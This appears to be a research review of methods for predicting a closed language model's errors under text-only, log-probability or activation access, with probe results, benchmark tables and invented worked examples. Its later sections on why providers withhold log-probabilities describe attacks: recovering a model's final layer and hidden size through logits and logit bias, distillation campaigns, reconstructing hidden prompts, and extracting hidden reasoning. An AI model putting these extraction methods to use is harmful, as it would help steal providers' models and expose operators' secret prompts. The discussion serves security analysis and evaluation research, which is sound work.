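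Over all questions, a model's own activations were not reliably better than other models' activations for predicting when it would be wrong. The probe on Gemma's activations was ahead by about 0.02 in predicting Gemma's errors on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best for predicting the other models' errors, so they may contain more information about the questions.

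Much of the information the probes used was about the question's topic. Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to their names and nouns and trained new probes on the resulting activations. On the factual sets, these probes kept 54 to 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance. On competition maths they kept 76%, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" indicate a hard topic. On school maths they were no better than guessing, since words such as "savings account" don't indicate how many steps a problem takes.

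### How shared difficulty hides private information

The models in this study were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. An invented example with 80% agreement shows why this makes private information hard to detect. A closed and an open model answer 60 easy and 40 hard questions:

| Questions | Both right | Only closed model right | Only open model right | Both wrong |
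|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy | 54 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 40 hard | 11 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| All 100 | 65 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

An outsider who knows only which questions are easy and which are hard can rank every easy question above every hard one. The closed model gets 57 of the easy questions and 18 of the hard ones right, so this ranking gives an AUROC of 0.82. On the 20 questions where only one model is right, the same ranking gives 0.5, because easy questions make up the same share of the closed model's successes as of its failures.

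Suppose the outsider can predict the open model's results perfectly and uses them to predict the closed model's. The AUROC over all 100 questions is 0.73, which looks respectable even though the predictor contains nothing specific to the closed model. On the 20 questions where the two models' results differ, the AUROC is 0, because the open model is right exactly where the closed model is wrong.

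Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the probes they had trained on all the questions, but tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations did better in all nine comparisons. The advantage remained after they added the larger Qwen3-32B as a competing source of activations. It was then 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC averaged over layers, with seven of the nine differences statistically significant, and 0.030 to 0.081 at the best layer.

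On mathematics there was no such advantage, and on school maths other models' activations often did better. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on a factual question depends on whether a particular model can retrieve the fact, while success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any capable model can recognise. The advantage on factual questions grew from the early-to-middle layers onwards, which fits the retrieval explanation.

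The paper puts the factual advantage at about 5%, which appears to be the share of the gap to a perfect AUROC that using a model's own activations closes. The published differences and percentages imply that the own-activation probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the factual disagreements, averaged over layers. So even with white-box access, these probes could barely predict which of the disputed questions the model would get right.

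The advantage also overstates what an outsider loses, because part of the gap comes from selecting questions on which information about the other model's success is misleading. In the invented example, perfect information about the open model lowered the AUROC on disagreements to 0, well below chance. Similarly, any information in another model's activations about that model's own success would mislead a probe on this subset. The finding is still evidence of private information, since each model's activations must contain something specific to that model.

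The trivia-trained probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues beat a text-based predictor on most new subjects. Ashuach and colleagues made a tougher comparison, using activations from another full language model, and most of the advantage of using a model's own activations disappeared. However, they trained and tested on the same datasets, so a model's own activations may still transfer better to new subjects. For the same reason, Zhou and colleagues go too far in claiming that uncertainty estimates with log-probability or white-box access are no better than external assessors. They cite earlier work for this claim and did not test it themselves.

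### Finding the errors peculiar to one model

An outsider can use an assessor or a surrogate to predict, from a question's difficulty, the errors that the closed model shares with other models. Errors that only the closed model makes are harder to predict from the question, and some of them are on easy questions. In the invented example, ten of the closed model's 25 errors are on questions that the open model gets right.

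Once the closed model has answered, though, these ten errors are the easiest to catch, because the open model gives a different answer. Suppose the two models also disagree on seven of the 15 questions that both get wrong. If the user accepts only matching answers, 73 are accepted and eight of those are wrong, an error rate of 11% instead of 25%. The other 27 go to a reviewer, who finds 17 errors and ten right answers. Private information could help separate the errors from the right answers in those 27, but the weak probe results on disagreements suggest that it would do this poorly.

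The comparison works less well if the open model is much weaker, since it will then disagree with many right answers. It also misses the eight errors where both models give the same wrong answer. For obscure facts, where the private signal seems to be strongest, the open model may be unable to answer correctly.

In those cases the user can ask the closed model the same question repeatedly, since varying answers can reveal a failed retrieval that an assessor or surrogate would miss.

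## Measuring what a lost level of access costs

Nobody outside the company can measure how much a closed model's activations would help, because the comparison requires them. With an open-weight model, a user can run every predictor with full access, hide the activations and then the log-probabilities, and record how far the AUROC falls at each step. The results apply to that model and those questions. Assuming the same drops for a closed model is riskier, because different methods may work best on it.

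### The withholding experiment

1. Choose an open-weight model that resembles the closed one, for example in whether it reasons before answering, and questions like those it will face in use.
2. Run the model on every question and save the answer, the stated confidence, the log-probabilities, the activations and some further sampled answers. Grade the answers.
3. Divide the questions into training, selection and test sets, and use the same division for every predictor.
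4. With full access, train the predictors, choose the best one on the selection set, and compute its AUROC on the test set.
5. Delete the activations and repeat step 4. Then delete the log-probabilities and repeat it again.
6. Subtract the AUROCs and compute an interval for each difference.

Some methods that depend on a deleted signal have text-only versions. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) replaces P(True) by asking the model ten times whether its answer is true and counting the replies. The text-only stage should include such versions, because a real user would try them and leaving them out would overstate the loss.

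Each level of access should also include the signals from the levels below it, and a logistic regression can combine them. In *Confidence Without Cause*, adding activations to nine other measurements, including entropy and prompt length, raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. The interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137. The outcome predicted was whether irrelevant details would lower the model's confidence in the right answer, but the same design works for predicting correctness.

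Choosing the best method on the test set causes the same bias as choosing a probe's layer there, and it favours white-box access, which offers more methods to choose from. Suppose every method has a true AUROC of 0.70, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.03. The best of 27 methods would score about 0.76 on average and the best of eight about 0.74. The difference of 0.02 would look like an effect of losing access, even though the methods are equally good. Methods tested on the same answers have correlated errors, so the real bias is smaller, but choosing the method on the selection set from step 3 avoids it.

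The interval should come from a paired bootstrap. The user samples the test questions with replacement to get a set of the original size, computes both AUROCs on that sample and subtracts one from the other. After 10,000 samples, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Pairing matters because an unusually hard sample tends to lower both AUROCs, and the subtraction cancels most of that shared change.

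### Equal labels and equal calls

Every level of access has to get the same number of graded answers. If a probe is trained on 2,000 of them, the text-only method should be a classifier trained on the same 2,000, with stated confidence, agreement and the text as inputs. Comparing the probe with raw stated confidence would mix the benefit of activations with the benefit of training.

Each access level should also get the same number of model calls per question. With one call, the text-only user has an answer and a stated confidence, and users with more access also have the log-probabilities or activations from that response. With ten calls, users at all three levels can also measure agreement among the answers. The experiment is worth running at both budgets because losing access may hurt predictions less when repeated samples can reveal some of the missing information.

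The results can then be expressed as the number of extra calls needed to make up for less access. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) provides such a figure for a different task, in which a language model predicts the next number in a series. A probe on the model's activations from a single pass did about as well as the average of 20 to 25 sampled predictions, so a text-only user would have needed 20 to 25 calls to match it.

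### An invented example

Suppose an open model answers 300 test questions and gets 210 right. With one call per question, the best predictor has an AUROC of 0.81 with full access, 0.77 without activations and 0.74 with text alone. The usual approximation gives the log-probability and text-only AUROCs standard errors of 0.027 and 0.029. If their errors have a correlation r of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is

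√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂) = √(0.027² + 0.029² − 0.027 × 0.029) ≈ 0.028

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or 0.055. The table applies the same calculation to each step.

| What the user loses | Fall in AUROC | 95% interval, 300 questions | 95% interval, 3,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.04 | −0.011 to 0.091 | 0.024 to 0.056 |
| Log-probabilities, once the activations are gone | 0.03 | −0.025 to 0.085 | 0.013 to 0.047 |
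| Both | 0.07 | 0.017 to 0.123 | 0.053 to 0.087 |

With 300 questions, the user can tell that losing both levels of access does some harm, but not which of them matters. The user would need about 2,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 0.03. Testing the two predictors on separate sets of 300 questions, instead of pairing them on the same set, would raise the margin for the log-probability step from 0.055 to 0.078.

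Now suppose that ten calls per question raise the three AUROCs to 0.82, 0.79 and 0.78. The total loss falls from 0.07 to 0.04, and the text-only user with ten calls slightly outperforms the log-probability user with one. Reporting only the one-call result would make log-probabilities look more necessary than they are for someone who can make ten calls.

### ARGUS: 27 methods on open agents, eight on closed ones

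The most direct evidence on whether such results carry over to closed models comes from *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduced a benchmark called ARGUS, in which an agent operating a computer receives a screenshot and an instruction and returns the coordinates of one click, which is right if it lands inside the target's box. The paper tested four open-weight agents (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and POINTS-GUI-G-8B) and three closed models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on four datasets, which gave 16 open and 12 closed combinations of model and dataset.

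For each item, the researchers collected one main click, five sampled clicks, three clicks after rewording the instruction and three after altering the screenshot. If a method needed inputs that the closed models didn't provide, they dropped it rather than approximating it, so each remaining method used the same formula on every model.

| What the method reads | Methods on open agents | Methods on closed models |
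|---|---|---|
| Token log-probabilities | 5 | 0 |
| Repeated samples | 6 | 3 |
| Agreement with the main click, with or without log-probabilities | 3 | 1 |
| Attention weights | 3 | 0 |
| Activations | 5 | 0 |
| The model's own assessment | 3 | 2 |
| Clicks after rewording or altering the input | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 27 | 8 |

The five methods that read activations include two trained probes: SAPLMA, a small neural network, and SEP, a logistic regression. The other three are density methods, which measure how unusual an activation vector h is compared with a reference group that has mean μ and covariance Σ:

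d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Its relative version subtracts the distance to a broader background group, so that a vector does not count as suspicious just because it is unusual in general.

A density or probe method had the highest AUROC in 13 of the 16 open combinations. Kumar and colleagues call this family the most stable, but only SAPLMA, SEP and the relative Mahalanobis distance were stable. The plain Mahalanobis distance did about as well as guessing, with scores between 0.39 and 0.58, and the relative version beat it every time, by 0.18 to 0.47. The family's average over all five methods was the highest in only one of the 16 combinations.

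The published AUROCs also allow a rough withholding experiment. The table takes the best method available at each level for three of the combinations.

| Agent and dataset | Full access | Without activations | Text only | Cost of losing activations | Cost of losing log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.889 | 0.804 | 0.735 | 0.085 | 0.069 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.881 | 0.780 | 0.660 | 0.101 | 0.120 |
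| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, UI-Vision | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.770 | 0 | 0.046 |

For UI-TARS on the easier ScreenSpot-V2, losing both levels lowered the score by only about 0.01. The drop therefore ranged from almost nothing to 0.22 within one benchmark. These figures favour full access, because they use the best of several methods, chosen after the results were known, and because the probes had labelled data that most text-only methods did not use. In the first row, agreement among five samples scored 0.505 for the 72B model, compared with 0.795 for the 7B model on the same screenshots. A result so close to guessing may mean that the five clicks hardly varied, in which case a higher temperature might have raised the text-only score.

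### Whether the best method carries over

Results on an open model can guide the choice of method for a closed one only if the methods rank in a similar order on both. Kumar and colleagues measured this similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the methods rank in the same order in two settings, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

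| Settings compared | Methods | Pairs | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All open combinations | 27 | 120 | 0.705 |
| Same open agent, different datasets | 27 | 24 | 0.79 |
| Different open agents, same dataset | 27 | 24 | 0.69 |
| Different open agents, same dataset | 8 | 24 | 0.616 |
| Closed combinations with each other | 8 | 66 | 0.127 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B and a closed model, same dataset | 8 | 12 | 0.08 |

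Open agents still agreed fairly well (0.616) when the researchers kept only the eight text-only methods, so the shorter list does not explain the drop to 0.08. The interval for the 0.08 ran from −0.22 to 0.37, so a weak relationship is still possible. Individual correlations ranged from −0.76 to 0.88. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the two highest, on OSWorld-G and UI-Vision, but its other two were −0.01 and −0.13, so its results do not show the consistently positive transfer that the paper describes.

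The comparison between open and closed models includes only one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which may be unusual. Results also differed widely among the closed models, so a user can't assume that a method chosen on Claude will suit Gemini.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, the best of the eight methods for Qwen2.5-VL-72B was to alter the screenshot and see whether the click moved. A user who applied the same method to Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have had an AUROC of 0.669, compared with 0.731 for the best method on that model. The gap would have been 0.026 on GPT-5.4 and 0.081 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is as large as the drop in AUROC from losing activations in the table above.

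On the closed models, stated confidence was the best method in six of the 12 combinations, and agreement between the samples and the main click was best in the other six. ARGUS calls this agreement score CCP, but in the study by Agnimo and colleagues, CCP stands for claim-conditioned probability, which needs log-probabilities.

### What single clicks can and cannot tell

ARGUS is a benchmark of single clicks on screenshots, so its rankings may not hold for written answers or for agents that carry out long tasks. Five samples per item is also a small number, and agreement might rank higher with more. Kumar and colleagues left one group of methods out of their main comparison because it needs at least ten samples.

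The closed models had a single attempt and no tools, which is unusual. GPT-5.4 got 36.7% of ScreenSpot-Pro right under these conditions, compared with 85.4% when it can crop and enlarge the image. A method that predicts errors without these tools may not predict the errors that remain with them. The paper also treats GPT-5.4's log-probabilities as unavailable, but a developer on OpenAI's forum obtained them, so the study may have left out a signal that some users could get.

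The highest closed-model AUROC, 0.966 for Gemini's stated confidence on ScreenSpot-V2, should be treated with caution. Gemini's confidence scores fell into two groups, and it was right on 95% of the 125 items with high confidence and 2% of the 148 items with zero confidence. Kumar and colleagues regard this split as a genuine signal. But Gemini got only 45% of this easy dataset right, while the open agents got 88 to 96%, and it sometimes mixed two coordinate formats in one reply. It also gave no confidence score in about half of its calls, close to the 54% of items with a score of zero. Kumar and colleagues say they recorded these scores as missing rather than zero, but anyone who reuses the data should check whether the zeros are real replies.

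### Broad comparisons on question answering

Agnimo and colleagues ran 46 methods on Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models. Their four tasks were short factual questions, long factual answers, questions about things that do not exist, and answers based on a supplied text. On short factual questions, every family of methods did better than guessing, and those that used log-probabilities did best. On answers based on a supplied text, most methods were close to guessing.

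Density methods did badly here, with the plain and relative Mahalanobis distances each among the five worst methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. The methods differed from those in ARGUS, which may explain the apparent contradiction. Agnimo and colleagues fitted their distances to answers in general, so a high score meant an unusual answer, and a model's wrong answers need not be unusual. They also did not test probes trained on correctness, which were the strongest methods in ARGUS. Kumar and colleagues describe their distance as "class-conditional", which implies that they used labels for it too.

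The two studies also differ on what changes the order of the methods. In ARGUS, a new dataset changed the order less than a new model did. Agnimo and colleagues found that a new task changed it more. Their Kendall correlation (another measure of rank agreement) was 0.30 to 0.71 between models on the same task, but 0.09 to 0.13 between tasks for the same model, which is almost no agreement. A likely reason is that all four ARGUS datasets require a click, while the definition of an error varies across the four text tasks. A method chosen on one set of trivia questions may therefore suit another, but its rank there is a poor guide to its rank on summaries.

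Other work suggests that text-only access can be nearly as good as log-probability access for predicting errors on some questions. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) compared entropy from log-probabilities with entropy from the frequency of repeated answers. Across six models, the frequencies gave an average AUROC 1.2% higher on MMLU and 0.7% higher on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Similar scores are expected if the frequencies estimate the same probabilities, but obtaining the frequencies took repeated calls to the model.

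*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 24 text-only methods on four models and four dataset settings. Methods that combined several signals and methods that had the model compare candidate answers did well under most conditions. A fair withholding experiment should therefore include a combined text-only predictor, since a single text-only score would be too easy to beat.

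### Why studies reach different answers

Probes clearly did best in ARGUS, but Sam and colleagues often matched or beat them with follow-up questions, and a text classifier matched the probe in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. Several differences between the studies could explain these conflicting results.

Weak baselines make activations look more valuable. In *Confidence Without Cause*, the probe was 0.16 ahead of a classifier that read the model's reasoning and 0.11 ahead of one that read the prompt. Its lead over a classifier trained on next-token entropy was only 0.033, which may be due to chance. The paper recommends comparing probes with this kind of entropy classifier by default. Even answer length can be a strong baseline. Agnimo and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.75 from the number of tokens alone when Llama 2 13B gave answers based on a supplied text,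 which was higher than every uncertainty method they tested.

How much the text reveals about a model's errors depends on the task. A written chain of reasoning can contain signs of haste or confusion that a text classifier can learn, but a pair of coordinates contains almost none, so text is a weaker alternative to activations in ARGUS than it would be on logic puzzles. For factual questions, a model's activations also seem to hold a little information about its errors that other models' activations lack, but this does not appear to be true for mathematics.

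Having only text access may be less of a handicap with newer models. In ARGUS, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.54 on the two agents specialised for clicking, 0.60 on the two general open models and 0.68 on the closed ones. Agnimo and colleagues used models from 2023 because their human-labelled dataset contains only answers from that period. Their ranking of methods is therefore weak evidence about models whose stated confidence is informative, or models that nearly always give their final token a probability close to 1 because they have reasoned first.

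Unequal budgets can determine which method wins a comparison. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares a trained probe for medical questions with a score that counts how many of three further samples agree with the main answer. That score can take only four values and isn't trained on the labels. The multiple-choice comparison had the opposite imbalance, since it compared repeated samples with log-probabilities from a single pass.

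More calls do not always help. Sun and colleagues asked each question in ten different wordings and trained a classifier on the replies. This mostly improved the ranking for models that were less than about 85% accurate. For models above 90%, the ranking tended to be worse than one based on a single stated confidence, by 0.048 on average. These results measure how well the ranking separated "yes" cases from "no" cases, but the area under the risk-coverage curve showed a similar pattern when they broke the task into ten sub-questions. A strong model may already rank its answers well, and combining the replies with a trained classifier can disturb that order.

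### Choosing a method

The table is a starting point for written answers. "Extra calls" means calls beyond the one that produces the answer, and "graded answers" means those needed for training. Calibration and testing need additional graded answers in every row.

| Access | Extra calls per answer | Graded answers | Try first | Likely to fail when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | None | None | Stated confidence, written after the answer | The model states the same few values |
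| Text-only | None | Thousands | Stated confidence combined with an assessor or a text classifier | The questions move to a new subject |
| Text-only | 5 to 20 | None | Agreement among repeated answers, averaged with stated confidence | The model repeats its errors |
| Text-only | 5 to 20, plus one to another model | Hundreds | Logistic regression on agreement, stated confidence and the second model's verdict | Both models make the same error |
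| Log-probability | None | None | Probability of the answer's tokens, or the margin between fixed options | The model reasons before it answers |
| Log-probability | About 50 short ones | About 1,000 | Follow-up questions with a linear classifier | The model says "yes" to nearly everything |
| White-box | None | None, but ten samples per training question | Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | The model repeats its errors |
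| White-box | None | Hundreds to thousands | Probe trained on correctness, combined with log-probabilities | The task or subject changes |

Combining scores is worth testing but doesn't always help. In ARGUS, averaging two scores beat the best single method in 19 of 64 cases on open agents and 10 of 36 on closed models. Agnimo and colleagues found that some methods that need more computation ranked answers much as plain sequence probability did, with correlations of at least 0.78, so the extra computation may add little.

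The user has to test the choice again on the closed model itself, whatever the table or an open model suggests. This test compares two to four candidate methods, including the cheapest, on several hundred graded answers from the closed model, generated at the settings people will use. The user trains the candidates and chooses one using half of these answers, then uses the other half to measure the paired difference between the chosen method and the cheapest one. If the interval for this difference includes zero, the cheapest method is the sensible choice until more graded answers show which is better.

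## Why providers withhold log-probabilities

Log-probabilities may help predict when a closed model will be wrong, but the provider may no longer return them. The explanations for this come mostly from researchers, developers and industry groups, and some are much better supported than others.

### What providers have said

Neither OpenAI's release notes for GPT-6 Astra nor Google's forum reply about its 3.X models explains why log-probabilities are missing. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, lists log-probabilities among the settings that reasoning models do not support, along with temperature and logit bias. When Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped returning log-probabilities overnight one October, developers in the thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* looked for an announcement and found none.

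In 2024, researchers used log-probabilities and logit bias together to recover part of several OpenAI models. OpenAI and Google then limited requests that combine the two features. This is the best-documented case of a risk leading to a restriction, but it does not explain why later models return no log-probabilities at all.

### Why outputs reveal the size of the hidden vector

A model computes its logits by multiplying the last layer's vector h by a fixed matrix W. Suppose h has only one entry and the vocabulary has three tokens: "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne". W is then a column of three numbers, say 2, 1 and −1.

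| h | Logits | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, −1 | −0.35, −1.35, −3.35 |
| 2 | 4, 2, −2 | −0.13, −2.13, −6.13 |
| −1 | −2, −1, 1 | −3.17, −2.17, −0.17 |

Each row's three logits are a point in three-dimensional space, and these points all lie on one line because only one number can vary. The log-probabilities in each row are the logits minus a constant, so the gaps between tokens are the same as in the logits. The gap between "Canberra" and "Sydney" is always half the gap between "Sydney" and "Melbourne", so an outsider can learn something about W from the log-probabilities.

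If h has d entries, the logits lie in a space of at most d dimensions, however large the vocabulary is. Once an outsider has d sufficiently varied logit vectors, every further one is a weighted sum of those, so with enough complete vectors the outsider can work out d.

They also reveal W up to a linear change. In the example, doubling W and halving h gives the same logits, so nobody can tell from the outputs which pair the model uses. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that the normalisation before the last step keeps h on a sphere, which narrows the uncertainty about W to a rotation or reflection.

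### What researchers recovered

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed the sizes they found but asked them not to publish the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models.

| Model | Entries in h | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
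| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo. The outputs spanned between 4,600 and 4,650 dimensions. The researchers guessed that the model's true embedding size was 4,096, because embedding sizes are usually powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the estimate.

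These results reveal only a small part of a model. The earlier layers are not linear, so the same argument does not extend to them. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, and Finlayson and colleagues argued that knowing the size alone would not help a competitor improve its own model. They also said customers could benefit by using the space of outputs as a signature to detect an unannounced update. That would help with correctness prediction, which needs the model to stay the same.

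The team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), explains how providers responded after the researchers notified them in December 2023. Google changed its interface after the 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Limiting the combined use of log-probabilities and logit bias made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

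Logit bias therefore seems to matter more for this risk than log-probabilities do. Carlini and colleagues could recover logits without log-probabilities if the interface accepted logit biases. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover complete outputs once a provider removed logit bias. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recovered logits, including the constant that log-probabilities hide, from the identities of the output tokens alone. Their method worked on all 128 test inputs for a small open model in each of three widely used programs for running models.

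A provider that removes log-probabilities but keeps logit bias is still exposed to extraction. If it removed logit bias instead, it could return a few log-probabilities with much less of that risk. Reasoning models on Microsoft's list support neither, so the extraction results are a weak explanation for the missing log-probabilities.

Predicting correctness also takes far fewer values than extraction. Finding a hidden size of 4,096 takes more than 4,096 outputs with more than 4,096 values each, or about 17 million values. Scoring 1,000 answers can take as few as 1,000 values, one per answer. An interface that returns one value at each position in the text gives an outsider one equation per position, but each position also adds an unknown vector h with thousands of entries. The outsider therefore cannot determine W without seeing values for thousands of different tokens at the same position.

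Short lists of log-probabilities can still reveal smaller details about a model. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used 20 log-probabilities from a single request to identify the number format of a model's logits. They found a 32-bit format in GPT-4 and a 16-bit format in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

### Copying a model by training on its outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Log-probabilities make each output more informative. In the Canberra example, someone copying the teacher from text alone sees "Canberra" and trains the student to make that token more likely. With log-probabilities, they can train the student to give "Canberra" a probability of 0.84 and "Sydney" 0.11. Estimating those probabilities from text alone would take many samples.

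The case for withholding log-probabilities is that distillation takes longer without them and each example provides less information, according to an article republished by O'Reilly, a technology publisher. The article is an outsider's view, and it argues that the risk of distillation does not justify removing a tool developers need for reliability. However, providers do have reason to worry about copying. In April 2026, according to LawAI, a White House memorandum warned of "industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities to distil American models, and a House committee advanced a bill on the subject.

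Models can be copied without log-probabilities, though. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from an industry body, names a model's written reasoning as a prime target. It describes methods such as getting the model to write out its reasoning, correct someone else's reasoning, or explain how it grades answers, all of which can work from text. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that Anthropic found over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, aimed at its models' reasoning, tool use and coding. According to the O'Reilly article, Anthropic has never offered log-probabilities, so these copiers must have worked without them.

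Withholding log-probabilities therefore makes copying less efficient but does not prevent it. The risk of copying is a reasonable argument against returning twenty alternatives for every token of a long answer, but a much weaker one against returning a single confidence value per answer, which would give a student model almost no information about how to choose each token.

### Hidden prompts and hidden reasoning

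Companies that build products on a model often put instructions before the user's message and keep them secret. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* trained a model to reconstruct hidden prompts from log-probabilities. It recovered, word for word, 60% of the coding prompts given to Llama 2 Chat, compared with 17% for the best earlier method, which used only text. The rate fell to 22% with Llama 3 Instruct, possibly because that model's post-training was more thorough.

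This risk is real, but the method used thousands of log-probabilities for each of up to 64 output tokens, which is again far more data than correctness prediction needs. Removing log-probabilities also doesn't make a hidden prompt safe. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary replies contain some information about a secret in the prompt even when the model correctly refuses to reveal it.

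Providers that hide a model's reasoning have a more direct reason to withhold its log-probabilities. Returning each reasoning token with its log-probability would expose the reasoning itself, which is what copiers most want. A provider could return log-probabilities for the visible answer only, but Yaldiz and colleagues found that the answer's token probabilities are almost always close to 1 after a model has reasoned. The values that are easiest to release may therefore be the least useful for predicting a reasoning model's errors. Hiding the reasoning has not fully protected it. In August 2026, WatersTechnology's *API security flaw highlights AI model vulnerabilities* reported that researchers had extracted hidden reasoning from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models by another method.

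### Values that vary between runs

Providers may also withhold log-probabilities because they are troublesome to support. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's interface returned slightly different values for identical requests, possibly because copies of the model ran on different hardware. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a participant complained that the values were unreliable and exposed this variation. The participant doubted that OpenAI would add them to its newer interface, but OpenAI later did, so the difficulty was evidently manageable.

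Small variations in log-probabilities between runs matter little for correctness prediction, because few decisions will change if an answer's probability is 0.84 in one run and 0.83 in the next. Losing log-probabilities altogether is more disruptive. The developer who started the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* had used them to measure confidence in answers based on retrieved documents, and had to remove them when switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini.

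### Limited forms of disclosure

Providers could return less than a full list of log-probabilities and still support error prediction. The table compares five ways to do this, assuming the provider does not offer logit bias.

| What the provider offers | What a predictor loses | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded values | Differences between very confident answers, if the rounding is too coarse | Approximate probabilities that help copiers |
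| The chosen token's value only | The margin, the entropy and the probabilities of other options | One probability per token |
| A daily limit on requests | Scores for all answers above the limit | The same information per request, and more in total if one person has many accounts |
| Full values for vetted users | Everything, for users who are not approved | Full values, but only to known customers |
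| A confidence score computed by the provider | The ability to check or change the calculation | One number per answer, which could help copiers select good answers |

How much information rounding removes depends on the scale. Most of the scores that Sun and colleagues computed were above 0.99. Rounding these to two decimals would leave only 0.99 and 1.00, so most answers would tie. Rounding the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), avoids this. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 have log-odds of 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2, which round to 5, 7 and 9. Coarse rounding would probably also hide the number format that Zhang and colleagues detected, since their method depends on exact values.

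The chosen token's log-probability is enough for scores based on the whole answer. It is also enough for P(True), because a reply of "True" with probability 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 for "False". For a time, GPT-5.4 returned only the chosen token's log-probability, apparently because of the fault that developers discussed in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. Other kinds of testing need values for many more tokens. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes a safety measure that tracks the logits of words associated with refusing a request, and only 2 to 3% of those words appeared among the top 20 tokens.

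Google has limited daily requests for log-probabilities. A developer in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached the limit for an older Gemini model after three requests, far too few to test whether the values predict errors. A higher limit would let developers run that test on several hundred graded answers, though perhaps not score every answer in a product. Finding the size of a GPT-3.5 model took up to 40 million requests. At 10,000 requests a day per account, that would take one account 11 years, but 24,000 accounts, the number in Anthropic's case, would need only four hours. A daily limit therefore protects a model only if the provider can stop people from opening many accounts.

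Vetting users addresses that problem, and OpenAI already does it for some specialised models. Its trusted-access programme offers a life-sciences model to approved organisations, and its Daybreak programme has separate tiers for approved security teams. If access to log-probabilities were vetted in the same way, approved users would lose nothing, but a small company might not qualify, and people without access could not repeat published results.

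A confidence score computed by the provider would suit reasoning models best, because it could draw on the hidden reasoning and the activations without revealing either. It might predict errors better than the log-probabilities that customers used to get. Since June 2026, OpenAI has been able to return an answer and moderation scores for both the prompt and the answer in the same response, and a correctness score could use a similar format. Unlike a verdict from the Decisions API, the correctness score could come from the model that wrote the answer.

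If a provider offered a confidence score instead of log-probabilities, customers would have to trust a number they could not recompute, from a company with an interest in making its model look reliable. They would still have to test the score on their own graded answers, and the provider would need to announce any change to the calculation. Someone copying the model could also use the score to discard answers that are probably wrong before training their own model on the rest. But the score would reveal much less than the text of the answer, which the provider already sells.

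## What outside evaluators can request and how to report what they lacked

AI developers often let outside organisations test a model before its release, mainly to find out whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. These evaluators sometimes get more access than ordinary customers, so their arrangements give some idea of what someone predicting a closed model's errors could ask for, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

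### The access evaluators have had

Most outside evaluators have had text-only access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues surveyed public evaluation reports up to January 2026 and found that access was inconsistent and usually lasted days rather than weeks. For example, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. AVERI, a new auditing institute, has proposed a scale of assurance levels for such work. According to Fortune (2026), the lowest level involves limited access and resembles the outside evaluations companies already use.

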